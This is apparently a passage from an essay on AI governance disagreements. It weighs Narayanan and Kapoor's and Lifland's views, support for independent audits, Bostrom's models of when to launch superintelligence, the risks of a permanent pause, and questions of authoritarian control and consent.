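They don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests with better models. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, put most weight on how much AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic.

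Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend much the same policy, with resilience at the centre and alignment as one defence among several. If that policy had depended mainly on expecting slow capability growth, they should have moved towards restrictions as they took faster progress more seriously. They didn't, which is good evidence that it depended instead on their views about bottlenecks and defence.

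It isn't conclusive, because they still doubt that AI can do open-ended research, and success at that would be the strongest evidence against their theory. A sceptical reader might also suspect that no evidence would change their policy. But they have said what would make them doubt their theory, and they are building tests to look for it.

Kapoor and colleagues have shifted their emphasis, though. Their 2025 essay stressed continuity with past technologies, but they now call for "dramatic institutional change". They agree that clinical trials will stop AI from curing diseases quickly, but say the next question is how to make trials faster. If AI improves faster than institutions can cope with, Lifland would slow AI down, while Kapoor would try to speed the institutions up. The two could agree exactly on how large the mismatch is and still make opposite choices, because they disagree about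 which response is more feasible and what happens if it fails.

### Can they support the same policy for different reasons?

People often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Legal scholars call this an "incompletely theorized agreement". In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed applying the idea to AI policy, where people worried about present harms such as biased algorithms were often at odds with people worried about future AI.

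Stix and Maas think such an agreement makes sense when people are unlikely to settle their underlying disagreement soon and a practical problem is too urgent to wait. One example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters held very different views about where rights come from. They also argue that experts have more influence when they present a united front. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty limiting those defences. Nanotechnology researchers argued bitterly in public in the early 2000s and, Stix and Maas think, missed a chance to shape policy.

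Independent audits of frontier AI companies are a good candidate today for a law that both sides could support without agreeing about superintelligence. In their joint piece for Asterisk, both sides say auditors should regularly evaluate the safety of AI systems during and at the end of training. *AI 2027* warns that a company could automate its research in secret and reach superintelligence before anyone outside noticed, which gives that side a special reason to want audits. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect an intelligence explosion, but they want governments to reduce their uncertainty about AI, and they want defenders to hear early about new capabilities.

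*AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but suggests that their policy conclusions may be right precisely because AI isn't normal. It argues that the West can't safely slow down its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

Support for audits has also outlasted the forecast the two sides once shared, since Lifland still wants outside evaluators inside AI companies. But in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the US government had yet to take concrete steps on the policies both sides support, such as transparency and auditing.

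Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can be too vague. Almost everyone can support "responsible AI development", because it doesn't commit them to anything. "Independent audits" is more specific, but a law would still have to specify which companies it covers, what auditors may see and who reads their reports. They also warn that such agreements are brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons may not know where they will disagree.

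For audits, that point probably comes when an auditor finds something. Suppose an auditor reports that a new model can do nearly all of a company's research. Lifland would want the company to stop and the government to be able to make it stop. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably want to warn defenders, check whether the model can handle open-ended work and publish the results. They would resist giving the government a general power to decide which models companies may release, because they expect officials to keep extending it.

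Dates affect how soon this happens. If such a model is ten years away, both sides can spend most of that time building a good system of audits, but if it arrives next year, they may have to decide what audits are for before that system is finished.

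## Which disputes come from different values?

Lifland and Kapoor disagree largely about which response to fast AI progress would work. But two people could agree on every forecast, including how dangerous AI is and how much a delay would help, and still choose differently because they care about different things. In the agreement test, they would share P and Q but differ on U. The clearest example is disagreement over how to weigh the harm a delay would cause.

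### What does a year's delay cost?

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Delaying it by a year would then mean that about 0.7% of the people now alive die. An unsafe superintelligence would kill everyone. So if only people now alive count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

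Suppose instead that future generations count equally, and that 8.2 trillion people will live if humanity survives, 1,000 times as many as are alive today. Extinction would then mean the loss of 1,000 times as many lives, while about 60 million would still be lost to the delay. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.0007 percentage points, or about 1 in 137,000.

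Iris counts only people alive now, and Jack counts future generations equally. If both expect a year's delay to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, Iris should oppose the delay and Jack should support it, even though they agree on all the facts.

The 0.7 figure assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch and would immediately start saving everyone, and that a delay has no other effects. It also counts every death equally, whatever the person's age. Suppose Iris counts years of life instead, and thinks superintelligence would give the people it saved only 10 more years each, while extinction would cost the average person 40. Her threshold then falls to about 0.18 points. Even if she counts deaths equally, her threshold is lower when AI is very dangerous. If the risk would still be 50% after the delay, half of the people who died while waiting would have died anyway, in expectation,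 so the delay needs to cut the risk by only about 0.37 points.

### Bostrom on both sides

Nick Bostrom has made the best-known arguments for both ways of counting. In *Astronomical waste* (2003), he pointed out that a very advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of happy people across the accessible part of space, so every year of delay in reaching that stage loses an extremely large amount of good. He still concluded that standard utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, should maximise safety instead of speed. If the resources of space will last a billion years, a year's delay wastes a billionth of them. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of 10 million years.

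Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will die without some such breakthrough. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would hold their yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy when

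(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom may not have changed his mind since 2003. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of his 2014 book, already lists the interests of present people as a reason to favour speed. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he would endorse that view overall. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view.

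### How long should Iris and Jack wait?

Most people who want a delay want superintelligence eventually, so they need to decide when to stop waiting. In Bostrom's basic model, that is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying now, m₁ is their yearly chance after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the remaining risk. Once the risk is below this level, the harm from another year of ordinary deaths outweighs the benefit of another year of safety research.

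Jack can use the same formula if m₀ stands for humanity's yearly chance of dying out from causes other than AI, and m₁ is zero. The table uses 0.7% for Iris's m₀ and 0.08% for Jack's, the rate that follows from McAleese's figures for other technologies. It assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch today, with a 20% chance of killing everyone.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Iris | Jack |
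|---|---|---|
| 2% | Launches now | Waits 82 years |
| 10% | Waits 12 years | Waits 31 years |
| 50% | Waits 4 years | Waits 7 years |

Whether Iris and Jack's different values matter now depends on how quickly they expect safety research to reduce the risk. If research removes 10% or 50% of the remaining risk each year, both want to wait today, and their different values won't matter for years. If it removes only 2%, they disagree immediately, because the first year of research would cut the risk by just 0.4 points.

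Bostrom's own figures give much shorter waits. With a 20% starting risk and research that removes 10% of it a year, he would have existing people wait about eight months, not 12 years. The waits are so short because he converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But most deaths come late in life, and only about 0.7% of people die in a given year. That rate will rise for people alive today as they age, so Iris should wait somewhat less than 12 years. Someone appalled by the eight months might blame Bostrom's ethics, but the same ethics would give a far longer wait with a more realistic death rate.

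In a more detailed model, Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once people have a working AGI to study, and to slow down again after a year or so. He therefore suggests reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Jack could also support a pause at that point, though he would probably want a longer one and wouldn't want to hurry beforehand.

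A medical breakthrough could also bring Iris's view closer to Jack's without changing her values. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then harm existing people less than waiting 10 years does now.

### People alive now have different interests

Iris's view still leaves open which living people to favour. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, an old person with a 6% yearly chance of dying should want to launch once the risk falls to about 36%. A healthy 20-year-old should want to wait, because on Bostrom's assumptions superintelligence wouldn't make her any less likely to die this year.

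Bostrom thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best launch date earlier. The best date is later on the view that a life is full at about 70 and later years add little, because the young then have a great deal to lose from a failed launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people value their remaining time highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

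Existing people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. One critic replied to Bostrom that they want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Another objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the critic said, the simple model would imply accepting certain death for almost 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model shows only what would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be misleading.

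Häggström was harsher in *Full speed ahead* (2026), where he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. But he writes that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. This worry is about an existing person, so he and Bostrom may disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about whose lives count.

Self-interest can even make safety research backfire. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. If a new technique cut the risk from 40% to 10%, a selfish developer could therefore decide to launch when nobody would have launched at 40%.

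### What if a pause never ended?

Two posts from November 2026 presented opposite views of the danger of stopping AI for too long. Grace fears stopping too little far more than stopping too much, and she expects development to restart after a halt. She adds that even badly designed rules will usually go wrong by slowing AI down more than intended. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks these people trust present society to make the decision but don't trust future people to reverse it.

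wolajacy would rather accept a moderate existential risk than never build superintelligence, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies". That preference is a value premise, but the argument against pausing also needs the forecast that AI development would struggle to restart, with only the steady improvement of chips left to drive it.

A made-up example shows how the value and the forecast combine. Suppose continuing with AI carries a 20% risk of extinction, and a pause would halve that risk but has a probability n of never ending. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a good future with superintelligence is worth 1, let v be the value of a future in which nobody ever builds it. The pause is the better choice if

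(1 − n) × 0.9 + n × v > 0.8

If n, the chance that the pause never ends, is below 11%, the pause is better even if never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction. The pause is also better whenever v, the value of never building superintelligence, is above 0.8, even if the pause is certain to be permanent. Someone who opposes this pause therefore has to think both that never building superintelligence would be a terrible loss and that the pause is fairly likely to lead to it. If they put n at 50%, for example, they must put v below 0.7.

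So wolajacy could support the pause without changing values if he or she accepted Grace's forecast. Grace could accept wolajacy's forecast and still support the pause if she thought a future without superintelligence would be good enough. The result also depends on how much the pause reduces the risk. If it cut the risk only from 20% to 19%, and v was 0.5, a 4% chance that the pause would never end would be enough to reject it.

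A pause might become permanent. Bostrom compares people who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but always thinks "not yet". Even without such procrastination, the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, and so always prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with broad control over the date. Some countries have banned human cloning for decades and may never lift the bans, though cloning promises far smaller benefits than superintelligence.

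In a discussion of *Bostrom goes unheard*, an older post about Bostrom's fear that humanity might never build AGI, one commenter argued that it is much better to stop too much than too little, because people would have a thousand years to correct that mistake but couldn't correct extinction. Jack finds this persuasive. Iris thinks a delay of 150 years is as bad as a permanent one, since everyone she counts will be dead by then. wolajacy's forecast, in which chips keep improving after investment collapses, also seems to imply a very long delay more than a permanent one, and whether that would be a disaster depends on whose lives count.

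### Authoritarian control or loss of control?

People also disagree about whether it would be worse for an authoritarian state to control superintelligence or for nobody to control it. Suppose two people agree on these chances:

| Outcome | Race ahead | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control and die | 20% | 10% |
| An authoritarian state controls AI | 5% | 25% |
| A good future | 75% | 65% |

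Slowing down is better if a future under the authoritarian state is worth more than half as much as a good one. Someone who thinks any human future is far better than extinction should slow down, and someone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction should race.

Each person's answer probably depends on what they expect the tyranny to be like, and not only on their values. It could last forever or collapse in 50 years, and its rulers could be cruel or merely intolerant of opposition. Forethought gives several reasons why extreme concentration of power would be bad, including that it probably favours amoral or malevolent people. That is a forecast about who would end up in charge, and someone who expected kinder rulers could share Forethought's values and be less alarmed.

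In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development a good deal, even though delay would harm people alive today. He wants governments at least to build the means to do so. But his main concerns about international restraint are that it could concentrate power and unwisely give ground to authoritarian states. His position therefore depends on the kind of restraint proposed, as well as on how he weighs these risks against the safety risks of AI.

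### May anyone take this risk without consent?

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is sure that the operation would lengthen the patient's life. An AI company that launched superintelligence would be making that kind of choice for 8.2 billion people, very few of whom had agreed. Many might refuse even if the launch raised their life expectancy. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once.

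A strict rule against imposing any risk of death without consent would forbid driving, though, so the rule needs a limit. A defender of the launch could add that the people who die during a delay didn't agree to wait. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will answer that disease killed those people, while the developers would be responsible for deaths from AI. If Iris counts a death that developers cause as ten times as bad as one they fail to prevent, her threshold for a year's delay falls from 0.7 points to 0.07. If she thinks nobody may risk other people's lives on this scale without their consent, no expected benefit would justify the launch. A vote or a treaty might provide something close to consent, but people who opposed the launch would still bear the risk.

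It can be hard to tell whether someone is making this objection. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Coxon's charge that AI companies are gambling with people's lives. Coxon might mean that the odds are too poor, or that the companies have no right to gamble at any odds. Making AI much safer would resolve only the first complaint.

### Forecasts that look like values, and values that look like forecasts

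Two people can accept the same level of risk and share the same values, yet still disagree about a pause. *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that a pause can make sense even if the risk of ruin from AI is only 5%. One critic replied that even at 5%, which he considered far too high, he wouldn't support the pause movement yet. He expected that campaigners would fail to stop the next few models, nothing terrible would happen, and people would be mocking the idea of a pause by the time a dangerous AI appeared. His objection was based on this forecast, and he could hold it while valuing the future as much as the people he was criticising.

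Preferences about dates are just as hard to interpret. Bostrom warns that what people say they want may not match their own interests, because they have different beliefs about the risk, care about their relatives, or hope for profit or glory. If a survey found that old people wanted AI to slow down, they might be thinking of their grandchildren, or they might believe the danger is greater than young people do.

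A forecast can also include a value judgment. *AI pause will likely backfire* describes permanent tyranny as "itself an existential catastrophe". Suppose two people both expect a 10% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of permanent tyranny. One counts tyranny as an existential catastrophe and reports a 25% risk of existential catastrophe, while the other doesn't and reports 10%. They disagree only about how bad tyranny would be, even though they seem to be making different predictions. Evaluative premises made up only 11% of the root divergences in the podcast arguments about existential risk, but disagreements of this kind could easily be classified under another heading.

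One way to separate values from forecasts is to ask each person how much a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction before they would support it. They can answer without estimating how much it would cut the risk. Iris would say 0.7 percentage points and Jack less than 0.001, while someone who objects to gambling without consent might refuse to name a figure. Iris's answer still depends on a forecast, because it would change if she stopped expecting superintelligence to cure ageing.
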